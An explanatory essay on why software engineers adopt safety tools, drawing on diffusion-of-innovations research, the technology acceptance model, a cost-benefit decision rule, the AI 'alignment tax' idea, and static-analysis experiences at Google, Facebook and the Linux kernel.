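# Why engineers adopt safety practices voluntarily, and whether AI evaluation and interpretability can spread the same way

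## How an engineer decides whether to adopt a safety tool

Software engineers can choose from many safety practices, meaning tools and habits meant to prevent a system from causing harm. Some check code for faults, and others run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. In artificial intelligence, some test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and others examine the computations inside it. Engineers use a few safety practices almost everywhere but go years without using others, even when the tools are free.

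Developers can neglect safety tools for years. In 1991, developers introduced a flaw in the X server, part of a window system that many computers use, that could let an ordinary user take full control of some machines. They found it in 2014 with cppcheck, a free tool for static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it. Cppcheck had existed since 2009, and several older tools could have found the same flaw, according to Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*.

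People may adopt a safety practice for reasons unrelated to the harm it prevents. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), a textbook on how new ideas spread, describes a village in Peru where a health worker spent two years urging two hundred families to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. One woman who boiled her water did so because of a local custom that sick people should avoid "cold" things, which included raw water. Boiling killed the germs in it, though she knew nothing about them. For engineers, the usual reason of this kind is engineering benefit, meaning gains in daily work such as less debugging, faster review or fewer failed releases.

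### Choices, defaults and mandates

Engineers do not always make the choice themselves. A default applies when the engineer chooses nothing. If a compiler comes with a check switched on, the check runs for everyone who never opens the settings. A mandate is a requirement to use a practice, and its reach depends on who sets it. An employer mandate binds the people who work for a company, as when the company blocks any code change that fails its tests. A platform mandate binds everyone who wants to use a service, as when an app store refuses programs that lack some protection. A government mandate has the force of law.

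In Rogers's account, American seat belts went through several of these arrangements. Car owners first paid for belts as an option. A federal law of 1966 put belts in every new car but did not require people to fasten them. In 1974 the government required a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver and front passenger had buckled up. The public disliked it so much that Congress reversed the law after about a year. In the late 1980s many states began to penalise people who rode without a belt. Rogers thought that decisions by an authority generally bring the fastest adoption, though the people who must carry them out may find ways around them.

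### What makes an innovation spread

Rogers explained how quickly people adopt an innovation mainly by five of its attributes. Relative advantage is how much better people think it is than what it replaces, in money, convenience, prestige or satisfaction. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, past experience and needs. A code checker that runs inside an engineer's existing editor is more compatible than one that needs a separate program. Complexity is how hard the innovation seems to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it increases. Trialability is how much people can experiment with the innovation on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

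All five are perceptions. Engineers who believe a tool wastes time will act on that belief, even if the tool actually saves a great deal of time. Perceptions can also take years to form. In the 1943 study of Iowa farmers on which much of the field is based, every farmer who adopted hybrid seed corn first planted it on only part of their land. On average, the farmers decided to adopt the seed about nine years after first hearing of it, although its results were very good.

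*Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, a chapter of Rogers's 1983 edition, reports studies in which the five attributes account for 49 to 87 percent of the variation in how fast innovations spread. The evidence is stronger for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity than for trialability and observability. Many of the respondents were American commercial farmers, who were concerned about money.

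Researchers disagreed about how much of relative advantage is financial. The economist Zvi Griliches found that profitability explained about 30 percent of the variation in the adoption of hybrid corn, and he expected social influences to cancel out in the long run. Rogers thought it ridiculous to treat economic factors as the only predictors, and pointed to hybrid sorghum in Kansas, where compatibility had mattered more than profit. A later reanalysis of Griliches's data found that profitability and compatibility complement each other. This suggests that the hours a software tool saves are an important part of its benefit, but probably not all of it.

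Safety practices are what the 1983 chapter calls preventive innovations, new ideas that people adopt to avoid a possible unwanted event in the future. Its examples include insurance, seat belts, soil conservation and inoculation. Such ideas spread slowly because the reward comes at an unknown time, if it comes at all, and because other people can observe little of the effect. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) again attributes the slow spread partly to delayed rewards. Witschey and colleagues apply the idea to security tools, whose benefit is usually that something bad does not happen. An engineer who installs a security checker and then suffers no attack cannot tell whether the checker prevented one, whereas the benefit of a faster compiler is noticeable the same afternoon.

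Most research on preventive innovations has been about health. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a 2023 study of solar power in Finland, found only a handful of studies that treat innovations outside health as preventive, some of them on information security.

### Usefulness and ease of use

A second line of research began with office computers. In his doctoral thesis, *A technology acceptance model for empirically testing new end-user information systems* (1986), Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model, which explains a person's use of a computer system mainly by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how strongly the person believes that the system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe that using it would be free of effort.

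Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed questionnaires to measure how useful and how easy to use people believe a program is, and tested them in two studies covering 152 users and four programs. In the first study, perceived usefulness correlated with reported use at 0.63, and perceived ease of use at 0.45. Taken alone, usefulness therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in reported use, and ease of use for about 20 percent. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use may work largely through usefulness, since people judge an easy system to be more useful. If that holds for safety tools, making a tool easier to use will help, but not enough to get engineers to adopt one they consider useless.

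### A decision rule

Neither theory says how much benefit is enough. A simple rule does, at the price of leaving a good deal out. Suppose that an engineer adopts a safety tool if

b + r·p·L·s > c

with the benefits and costs in hours of work per year. The letters stand for the following:

- b is the engineering benefit, the ordinary work that the tool saves.
- r is the share of failures that the tool prevents.
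- p is the chance of a failure in a year without the tool.
- L is the total loss from a failure, whoever suffers it.
- s is the share of L that falls on the adopter.
- c is the cost of the tool, including the time to learn it, wait for it and deal with its mistaken warnings.

The product r·p·L is the total loss, across everyone affected, that the tool prevents in an average year. Multiplying it by s gives the part that the adopter would have suffered.

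Suppose, for example, that a tool takes 20 hours a year to use and prevents half of all failures. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that wastes 10,000 hours in total, 5 percent of them the engineer's. The tool's expected safety benefit to everyone is 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50 hours a year, but the engineer's share is only 2.5 hours. The engineer therefore adopts the tool only if it also saves more than 17.5 hours of ordinary work a year. If it saves only 10, the engineer doesn't adopt it, even though using it would save everyone combined a net 40 hours a year.

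With b at zero and the other numbers unchanged, the engineer would adopt the tool for safety alone if they bore more than 40 percent of the loss, if the chance of failure exceeded 8 percent a year, or if the tool required less than 2.5 hours of work. Defaults can matter partly because a tool that arrives switched on and configured takes less time to start using.

It can make sense for an employer to require a tool that none of its engineers would pick. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the employer would bear 60 percent of the loss. Its share of the safety benefit is then 30 hours, which exceeds the 20 hours of working time that the tool takes up. But if nearly all of the loss falls on customers or strangers, the employer has as little reason to adopt the tool as the engineer does, and pressure to use it has to come from a platform, a government, or a law that makes the employer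 pay for the damage.

The engineer also has to estimate the quantities that drive the decision, and experience is a poor guide to some of them. If the chance of failure is 1 percent each year, about 67 in 100 engineers would never see a failure in a forty-year career without the tool, and about 82 would never see one if the tool halved that chance. Hardly anyone could learn from their own career that the tool halves the risk, but they would know within weeks roughly how much time and money it takes and how much it saves. It remains rather unclear how people's beliefs about p and L affect adoption. *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention*, a dissertation from Tampere in Finland, lists the probability and severity of the unwanted event as topics that still need study.

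The rule describes an engineer who weighs average outcomes and cares only about their own. Real engineers may fear a rare disaster more than its average loss warrants, which is why people buy insurance. They may care about their users, which has the same effect as a larger s. They may also enjoy the standing that comes with careful work, which belongs in b if it can be measured in hours. Leaving out these motives mostly makes the rule underestimate voluntary adoption. The rule also leaves out delay, which has the opposite effect because people tend to give less weight to a loss that is years away.

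### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make sure a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want it to do. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry explains that this includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, which leaves developers no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance.

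Wiktionary's earliest quotation for *alignment tax* comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2017 that aligning an advanced system would add significantly to its development time. One response is to persuade developers to accept the tax, and the other is to reduce it. Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) discusses two ways to reduce it: designing algorithms that are easier to align, and finding ways to align existing algorithms without making them less capable.

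*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it. Leike worries that a large tax would keep companies in a highly competitive market from adopting alignment techniques.

In the decision rule, the tax on a practice is c − b, its cost minus its engineering benefit, and the engineer adopts the practice if r·p·L·s is larger than the tax. With the invented numbers above, the engineer would accept a tax of less than 2.5 hours a year. The tax is negative when the safer method also performs better, a possibility some alignment researchers take seriously, and the engineer would then adopt the method even without considering safety.

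### What the evidence can show

Studies of adoption rely mainly on surveys, deployment records and trials, and these differ in what they can establish about causes.

Surveys show which beliefs and circumstances accompany use, but they have trouble showing which came first, because an engineer who uses a tool every day may come to think it useful for that reason. According to the 1983 chapter, most diffusion research has this weakness, since researchers asked about people's present perceptions to explain past decisions. Relying on people's reports of their own behaviour is another weakness. The highest correlation in Davis's paper, 0.85, is between how useful people said a program was and how much they said they would use it. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a later test of the model with an electronic mail system, measured actual use instead. Sampling can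 also mislead. Witschey and colleagues found so few users of security tools in their first sample that they recruited more through mailing lists for such tools, and they could not rule out that the two groups differed in other ways.

Deployment records are a company's or project's own logs of what happened, such as which warnings engineers fixed, which checks they switched off and how many releases failed. They capture behaviour in real work at full scale. When a company changes one thing, such as when a warning appears, and behaviour shifts immediately, that is fairly good evidence that the change caused the shift. The evidence is weaker when several things changed together, or when the keenest teams adopted the tool first and would have improved anyway. Companies also choose which results to publish.

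Researchers can deal with most of these problems by running a trial, in which they assign a tool to some people at random and compare them with the rest. But such a trial measures the tool's effect on people who have it, and gives little evidence about whether they would have chosen it. To learn what causes adoption, researchers have to randomise the suspected cause. To test the effect of defaults, for example, they could give half of the engineers a tool that is on by default and the other half the same tool switched off.

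Rare failures are also hard to study in trials. Rogers recounts that in 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the middle of the voyage. With a death rate near 40 percent, one voyage was enough to show the effect, though the British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. A failure that affects one project in a hundred each year is far harder to study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a tool halves that rate, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would have to follow about 4,700 projects in each group for a year. They can much more easily measure b and c, which show up within weeks, and estimate r indirectly from the faults a tool finds.

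## What predicts the use of safety tools in surveys of developers

Witschey and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to study quantitatively why developers use security tools. They asked developers how strongly they agreed with statements about their tools, colleagues and employers, and checked which answers correlated with using security tools.

The first round of the survey went to developers at 14 companies and included 70 statements about adoption. After a correction for the number of tests, 39 of the statements correlated with use of security tools. But of the 194 people who reported how often they used these tools, 130 never or almost never did, and only 16 did so frequently. The researchers therefore sent the second round, with only the 39 statements, to five mailing lists for users of security tools. They offered gift cards, and many of the replies seem to have come from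 bots. They threw out the 313 replies that took less than five minutes and analysed the remaining 61 together with the first round.

The survey's results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. Here, the odds ratio is how many times the odds of using security tools multiply when a developer's agreement rises by one point on a five-point scale, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree". Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of using the tools. One more point of agreement goes with a 53 percent chance if the odds ratio is 4.46, and a 27 percent chance if it is 1.49.

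The table gives some of the results. The last column, r², is roughly the share of the variation in use that each answer accounts for on its own.

| What the developer agrees with | Odds ratio | r² |
|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 0.35 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 | 0.36 |
| They are cost-effective | 3.95 | 0.20 |
| I actively look for information about them | 3.70 | 0.29 |
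| They make my job easier | 3.62 | 0.25 |
| They speed up my work | 3.21 | 0.22 |
| People here who use them have more prestige | 3.16 | 0.17 |
| Insecurity in my software would put important resources at risk | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| Security is very important for my software | 1.49 | 0.05 |
| Insecurity in my software would cause problems for customers and users | 1.46 | 0.04 |

Concerns about harm are among the weakest predictors, and concern about harm to customers is the weakest of all 39. This is expected under the decision rule in the previous section, because most of that harm falls on people other than the developer.

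The top predictor, observability, is more surprising because preventive innovations are supposed to be hard to observe. But a colleague can watch a tool flag a faulty line and the programmer fix it, which is some evidence that the tool works and doesn't take long.

The same research group had earlier interviewed 42 professional developers. Some worked on software that only trusted people could use, so they saw no need for security tools. Others thought a tool wasn't worth the time it took to install, and one said that one tool's interface made simple tasks "a nightmare". Every interviewee whose employer required security tools used them. Witschey and colleagues contrast this with hospitals, where staff often work around rules requiring them to scan barcodes on patients and drugs. They suggest that developers comply because the tools help them work. That may be right, but the interviews relied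 on the developers' own accounts, and a developer can run a required tool and ignore most of its warnings.

### How far to trust the ranking

The survey counted people as frequent users if they usually ran security tools themselves or if the tools analysed their code automatically whenever they submitted or built it. In many companies somebody else will have set up the automatic analysis, so the survey didn't separate voluntary use from required use. The results therefore partly reflect what employers do, and it is hard to say how much.

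The mailing lists are a bigger problem. The researchers counted occasional users as users, and on that count 59 of the 123 users came from the lists, compared with only 2 of the 132 non-users. Anything that distinguishes list subscribers from ordinary company developers will therefore look like a predictor of use. Subscribers to a list about a security tool, for example, are almost by definition people who look for information about such tools. All 39 statements had correlated with use in the first round, so the lists can't have created the associations, but they may well have exaggerated some of them. The company sample also had weaknesses, because managers or other contacts chose whom to invite and most of the answers came from a few of the companies.

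Small differences in the ranking mean little. Only about 140 people responded to each of the top two statements, and ranking them by r² reverses their order. The gap between ratios near 4 and ratios near 1.5 is much more convincing.

Many of the predictors also overlap. Witschey and colleagues put all 39 into one model and removed statements until doing so no longer improved it, which left twelve. Having seen others use the tools was still the strongest predictor, at 3.69, and making the job easier came next, at 2.91. The procedure removed cost-effectiveness, superiors' expectations and all three statements about the importance of security. Superiors may still matter, because the procedure discards a predictor when others provide much the same information. One of the twelve remaining predictors was whether security tools analyse the developer's software when it is built or tested, which the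 employer often decides.

These survey results don't establish what causes developers to use security tools. Developers who already use them probably notice colleagues who do the same, and managers may expect people to use tools that are already popular on the team.

### Learning from colleagues

*How Do Users Discover New Tools in Software Development and Beyond?* (Murphy-Hill, Lee and colleagues) describes how tools pass from one person to another. One of the 18 programmers interviewed had changed a lot of code based on recommendations from FindBugs, a free static analysis tool. A coworker received an automatic notice of the changes and asked why there were so many. The programmer showed him a FindBugs report, and the coworker downloaded the tool and began using it.

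Twelve of the 18 chose watching a colleague as one of the most effective ways to discover a tool, more than chose any other way. They said they trusted their colleagues and could see the tool solving a real problem. But discovering a tool this way was rare. The researchers extended the study by having 76 students and other workers keep diaries of the tools they discovered. The entries suggested that an average person learns of a tool through a colleague's recommendation about once every two months, and by watching a colleague about once every eight months.

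The diaries also cast some doubt on how well this works. Computer science students and software developers tended to rank exploring a program by themselves as most effective. Six weeks after finding a tool by chance, participants were frequently using 7 of the 13 tools they had found by exploring, but none of the 5 that a colleague had recommended, though they still used 4 of those occasionally. The numbers are tiny, and most of the tools had nothing to do with safety, so I would not conclude much from them.

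Public health has better evidence about cause. *Socio-PLT* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2012) describes an HIV prevention programme in several American cities. The people at risk mostly knew how to protect themselves, but 31 to 49 percent of those surveyed had done something extremely dangerous in the previous two months. Researchers asked bartenders to identify popular customers, then taught these customers in four 90-minute sessions how to recommend safer behaviour to their peers. Dangerous behaviour fell by an average of 15 to 24 percent. The programme started at different times in different cities, which makes it less likely that something else caused the fall. Peers can evidently spread a preventive practice, at least when somebody recruits and trains them.

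What predicts developers' adoption of secure programming practices is still a fairly open question. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* appeared in 2015, but the 2024 research agenda *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)* still leaves to future work the question of how pressure from team leads and peers affects developers' intentions to adopt secure coding practices.

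A newer study avoids some of the survey's weaknesses, though it is about AI coding assistants rather than safety tools. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, measured use from a large software company's logs, then interviewed 27 pairs of developers. The members of each pair had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but one used the assistant much more than the other. Over two months, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5.

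Their shared manager and team can't easily explain the gap between frequent users and the others. The frequent users more often treated the assistant as a collaborator and kept experimenting when it failed, while the others more often saw it as one more feature and soon gave up. Colleagues still mattered, since a demonstration on the team's everyday tasks could change how useful developers thought the assistant was. Miller and colleagues also cite research in which strong peer influence backfired because it raised expectations that the tool failed to meet.

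### Adopting a tool and adopting a way of working

An engineer can try a code checker alone on one file and uninstall the checker the same day. A methodology (a prescribed set of steps for developing software) is harder to try because it changes how a whole group works.

In 2002 Cynthia Riemenschneider, Bill Hardgrave and Fred Davis published a study of 128 developers at a large American company that was introducing its first methodology. According to *RESISTANCE IS FUTILE*, a University of Arkansas press release about the study, the developers had six weeks of training and then received a written instruction to start using the methodology. Six weeks later they completed a questionnaire about whether they intended to follow it. The researchers compared five existing theories of adoption, including Davis's own technology acceptance model, and found that none contained all of the factors that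 mattered most.

Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider (2003), in *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies*, report that four factors directly influenced developers' intentions to follow a methodology: how useful they thought it was, how compatible it was with their work, social pressure, and the company's mandate. The mandate's effect was statistically significant but the weakest of the four. Hardgrave and colleagues considered this pattern quite different from the usual one for tools, and concluded that a mandate isn't enough to guarantee that developers keep following a methodology.

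This seems to conflict with the security survey, in which superiors' expectations came second. I think differences in who was being compared explain most of the conflict. Witschey and colleagues surveyed people with different employers, some of whom expected them to use security tools and some of whom didn't. In the methodology study, everyone was under the same mandate, so the researchers could compare only how strongly each developer felt bound by it. The mandate also came with no stated reward or penalty, as the University of Arkansas' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!* points out, and the researchers thought this might have weakened it. They also measured intentions, which may differ from what the developers went on to do.

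Hardgrave gave a reason why developers are harder to persuade to adopt methodologies. A methodology may make a company more productive in the long run without helping individual developers in the short run. If the company pays developers for their individual output, following the methodology is against their interest. In terms of the decision rule, the engineering benefit is positive for the employer but zero or negative for the engineer.

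Many safety practices combine a tool with a way of working. For example, a team might run a static analysis program and agree to fix every serious warning before a release. That agreement only works if the whole team keeps to it when a deadline is close. A survey of who runs the program can show wide adoption in teams that have no such agreement.

Developers also need time, which only an employer can provide. Miller and colleagues found that when managers expected more output but gave no support, developers often lacked the time to learn tools that would have saved them time. *Practical Feasibility of Sustainable Software Engineering Tools and Techniques* (2026) reports similar complaints from workshops and a survey. Developers were reluctant to take on tools that created extra work, and one said, "We barely get time to test applications at the moment". Participants repeatedly asked for support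 from senior colleagues, and named technical leads and executives as people who could require the tools or make them easier to adopt. The study collected opinions about what would help, so it can't show whether developers would have used the tools.

### Choosing a programming language

Developers also make a decision about safety when they choose a programming language, since some languages rule out whole classes of mistakes, but other factors usually matter more to them. In *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) asked 1,679 people, nearly all of them professional programmers, how much each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project. The availability of open source libraries, which are free collections of ready-made code, ranked first, with more than 60 percent calling it a medium or strong influence. The next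 four were existing code that the project extended, the group's existing use of the language, the respondent's familiarity with it, and the team's familiarity with it. Safety and correctness ranked tenth, although they mattered more in larger companies.

The respondents were volunteers, most of whom came from technology websites, so they probably cared more about languages than the average programmer does. But records of what programmers did show the same pattern. Meyerovich and Rabkin examined more than 200,000 open source projects, following developers from project to project. A language's popularity and the developer's previous use of it were enough to predict over 75 percent of the choices. Compatibility, in Rogers's sense, seems to matter a great deal, and a safer language with few libraries starts at a severe disadvantage.

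Programmers may value a safety feature for reasons other than safety. Meyerovich and Rabkin asked about static types in a survey of 96 professionals taking an online course. Static types are declarations that let a computer check, before a program runs, that each part receives the kind of data it expects. Only 8 percent agreed that most of the value of static types lies in finding bugs. About 45 percent said that types make code more readable, and almost as many said that they improve safety. Only 36 percent saw the value of static types, compared with 62 percent for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program by running them. The course used Ruby, which lacks static types, so its students were probably more sceptical of them than most programmers.

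Programmers' ratings also depended on how a feature was presented. In another group from the same course, programmers rated interfaces, which describe what a piece of code must provide, as far more important than static types, even though few languages have interfaces without static types. In *Socio-PLT*, Meyerovich and Rabkin suggest that it is hard to persuade programmers to use static types partly because they try out a new language on small programs, while the benefits of static types may only become apparent in large ones.

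## Static analysis: when warnings arrive and how many are wrong

Developers can have a safety tool and still ignore its warnings. Static analysis is useful for studying this because several companies have recorded which warnings their developers acted on, and some have delivered similar warnings in more than one way. Whether developers act on a warning seems to depend heavily on when it arrives and how often earlier warnings have wasted their time.

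### What developers complain about

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company, and watched most of them work with a tool. All 20 thought static analysis was beneficial, but 19 felt that many tools didn't explain their warnings well enough for a developer to tell what was wrong, why it mattered and what to do instead. Seventeen had trouble adapting the tools to their needs. Most of the group, for example, wanted to set certain warnings aside for a while and couldn't. Fifteen had problems fitting the tools into their work, and 14 disliked the output, which could run to thousands of warnings, many of them false. One recalled scrolling through a long list from FindBugs that seemed like "a bunch of junk to sift through".

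The developers also used the tools for reasons tied to their ordinary work. Seven valued how a tool helped their team, for example by enforcing a shared coding style. Five liked having a computer do the tedious searching, and three used a tool because it came with their programming environment.

Most of the complaints concern the decision rule's c, the burden of using the tool. But everyone in the study had already used static analysis, so we can learn little from the interviews about developers who never try it. We also can't tell from them which complaints matter most, since people may complain about a problem and still tolerate it. Google and Facebook provide better evidence on that point, because they changed how they delivered warnings and recorded what happened next.

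### Three failed attempts at Google

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to make FindBugs part of the company's daily work. In 2006, Google began running it every night on all of the company's code and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs in the Java code, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual work and they found it distracting to sort new problems from old ones.

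The team in charge of FindBugs then began sorting the new warnings by hand and filing bug reports for the most important. In one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed 1,746 bug reports, but fixed only 640 of the problems, or 16 percent of those reviewed. At least 1,106 warnings therefore led to a bug report but not a fix. False warnings can't explain that gap, because many of the bugs were real but not important enough for anyone to change code that already worked.

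The third attempt put the warnings into code review, where another Google engineer has to read and approve every change before it joins the company's shared code. FindBugs posted its results as comments on the change. Developers could hide false warnings and choose how confident the tool had to be before they saw a result. Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its code review software. Developers had lost confidence in the tool because so many of its warnings were useless to them, and colleagues with different settings saw different results for the same code. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that some results arrived late or out of date. In 2014 only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them did so only once.

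Code review is also where Google's later tools succeeded, so showing warnings there can't have been enough by itself.

### Errors that stop the build and comments in code review

Google's later tools depended on a different way of counting mistakes. Sadowski and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This includes a correct warning that the developer misunderstands and ignores, but not a mistaken one that leads the developer to tidy up confusing code.

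One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the check was wrong. It was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this. The new wording helped developers use the results without making the analysis any more accurate.

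The most disruptive place to report a fault is the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Google repeatedly found that its developers ignored compiler warnings, so it turned some checks into errors, which stop the code from compiling until the developer fixes the fault. Since a mistaken error would block correct code, a check qualifies only if it produces no effective false positives. It must also be easy to understand, concern correctness rather than style, and have an easy fix, preferably one a program can apply.

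Error Prone, Google's tool for Java, began with a check for a single mistake. Java programmers often call a function that takes a value and a message, and displays the message as an error if the value is missing. If they swap the two, the function checks the message, which is never missing, instead of the value. Before the Error Prone team turned on a check like this, it ran the check over all of Google's code, generated fixes, and sent them to the teams that owned the code. After that, developers saw the error only in code they had just written. In a survey of people who had received such fixes, 57 percent were happy to have them and 2 percent responded negatively.

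When Google asked developers about the faults, they considered 74 percent of those the compiler reported to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those in code that had already passed review. Sadowski and colleagues explain this difference by a survivor effect, in which testing and code review have probably already removed the more serious faults from existing code. The difference may therefore not be due to when the warnings arrived.

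A platform called Tricorder shows faults that a computer can't detect so reliably as comments in code review. Up to 10 percent of these comments may be effective false positives, because developers don't expect feedback during a review to be perfect. Sadowski chose this limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it suited developers well. Each comment has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction, and authors can often click a third button to apply a suggested fix. The Tricorder team divides the "Not useful" clicks by the total for all three buttons. An analyser goes on probation if its rate reaches 10 percent, and the team may switch it off if the rate exceeds 25 percent. In 2014 the rate for all analysers together settled at around 5 percent.

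These clicks are an imperfect measure of effective false positives. Some developers ignore a comment without clicking anything, which makes the rate too low, while others fix the fault in their own editor, which makes it too high. Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2015 that Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, but people clicked "Please fix" or "Not useful" fewer than 800 times a day. Most of the findings concerned lines the developer hadn't changed, so they never appeared in the review, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone read.

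It is also debatable how voluntary this adoption was. Google's management typically didn't require engineers to use static analysis. But Tricorder's main checks were on by default, reviewers usually withheld approval until the author had dealt with every comment, and nobody could ignore a compiler error. A compiler error is in effect an employer mandate, although Google imposed it only after specialists had done most of the work of complying. At other companies, policy seems to matter to a minority of users. In *Why Do Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools?* (Wright and Ali, 2020), about 30 percent of the developers studied used the tools because of company policy, while almost 80 percent said the tools helped them write better code. These figures come from a review of developer studies, *Why do or why don’t software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025).

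### The same analysis at night and at code review

Google changed both the accuracy and the timing of its warnings, so its experience doesn't show the separate effect of each. Facebook came closer to separating these effects with Infer, an analyser that looks for faults such as code that tries to use a missing value. Infer can follow a value through several files, which most of Google's checks couldn't do.

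At first, Infer ran once a night over all the code for Facebook's Android app. The Infer team looked through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The team thought fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false, but the fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolve, was near zero.

The team then had Infer analyse each change when a developer sent it for code review and comment only on faults that the change introduced. The fix rate rose to more than 70 percent, although the analysis and its rate of false positives stayed the same.

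Facebook's developers gave two reasons for this. The first was context switching: a developer who gets a report about old code has to put other work aside and recall how the old code works, while a developer in code review is already thinking about the code. The second was relevance. The person who introduced an old fault may have left the company, and whoever receives the report may never have worked on that code, but the author of a new change is usually the right person to fix a problem in it. Both reasons also make speed important, and the team aimed to deliver results within 15 to 20 minutes because comments that took an hour might miss the review.

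Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even though this was a before-and-after comparison with only 20 to 30 issues in the first phase. Even if developers had fixed 2 of 20 issues, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fix rate would extend only to about 32 percent. A bigger problem is that several things changed at once. The nightly list covered old code that people were already using, apparently without much trouble, whereas the review comments covered unreleased code. New code is less risky to change, and a reviewer could see whether the author had ignored a comment. Moving Infer to code review clearly helped a great deal, but it is uncertain how much of the gain came from timing alone.

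A much larger set of warnings, about the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, also supports the point about relevance. *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) covers 2,125 reports from Coverity, a commercial analyser. Developers assessed 71 percent of the reports about files less than two years old, but 54 percent of those about older files. One developer suggested that the people who created the newer files were more often still active and interested in them.

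Developers may also value an analysis with a lower fix rate if it helps them with a difficult problem. Facebook's Android engineers wanted part of their app to run several tasks at once, which can cause faults when two of them use the same data at the same time. Such faults are hard to debug, so the engineers asked the Infer team for help finding them. Developers fixed only about half of the issues the new analysis reported, but they said they appreciated the reports. The engineering benefit, b, was large and easy to notice in this case.

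Lists of old faults can work too, if the readers are specialists. Zoncolan, Facebook's analyser for security and privacy faults, comments on a developer's change only for the kinds of fault it detects most reliably. Less certain findings go to the security engineer on duty. The rest go on a dashboard of findings in existing code, which security engineers search and filter. Overall, people acted on about 80 percent of the findings. In one six-month period, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe faults at code review and found another 122 in existing code. Ordinary developers at Google had ignored a similar dashboard, but Facebook's was for security engineers, whose job is to find these faults.

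### Why accurate tools give so many false warnings

When faults are rare, even an accurate tool can produce more false warnings than true ones. Suppose developers submit 10,000 changes, and 100 of them contain a certain kind of fault. A tool catches 90 percent of the faulty changes and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 9,900. It gives 90 true warnings and 99 false ones, so slightly more than half of its warnings are wrong.

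In general, if a share f of changes is faulty, the tool catches a share d of the faulty ones, and it raises a false alarm on a share a of the sound ones, then the share of warnings that are false is

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + d·f]

To meet Google's 10 percent limit in this example, the tool could give only 10 false warnings alongside its 90 true ones. That is 10 in 9,900 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, or a tenth of the original rate. Correct warnings that developers ignore would also count toward the 10 percent.

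The table shows how the same tool would perform on faults that are more or less common, again with 10,000 changes.

| Share of changes with the fault | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The tool would meet Google's limit for the common fault but fail badly for the rarest one, even though it recognises both equally well. This puts safety practices at a disadvantage if the failures they are meant to prevent are rare.

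A tool whose warnings are wrong half the time may still be worth using, judged only by the time it takes. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, puts the time to inspect a false alarm at 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, the 99 false warnings would take between 17 and 33 hours, or 11 to 22 minutes for every real fault the tool catches. Many companies would gladly spend that time. Coding agents (AI systems that write and revise code over many steps) may reduce it, since *CodeCureAgent* (2025) reports plausible automatic fixes for 968 of 1,000 warnings.

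Developers who have just investigated several false warnings may not read the next one. Guo and Engler found signs of this in Linux. For each of the two Coverity checks with the highest false positive rates, developers assessed 72 percent of the first reports, but only 37 and 41 percent of the later ones. For all the checks together, the figure fell only from 63 to 59 percent. Developers may also have tired of the two checks because assessing their reports meant reading code in several places.

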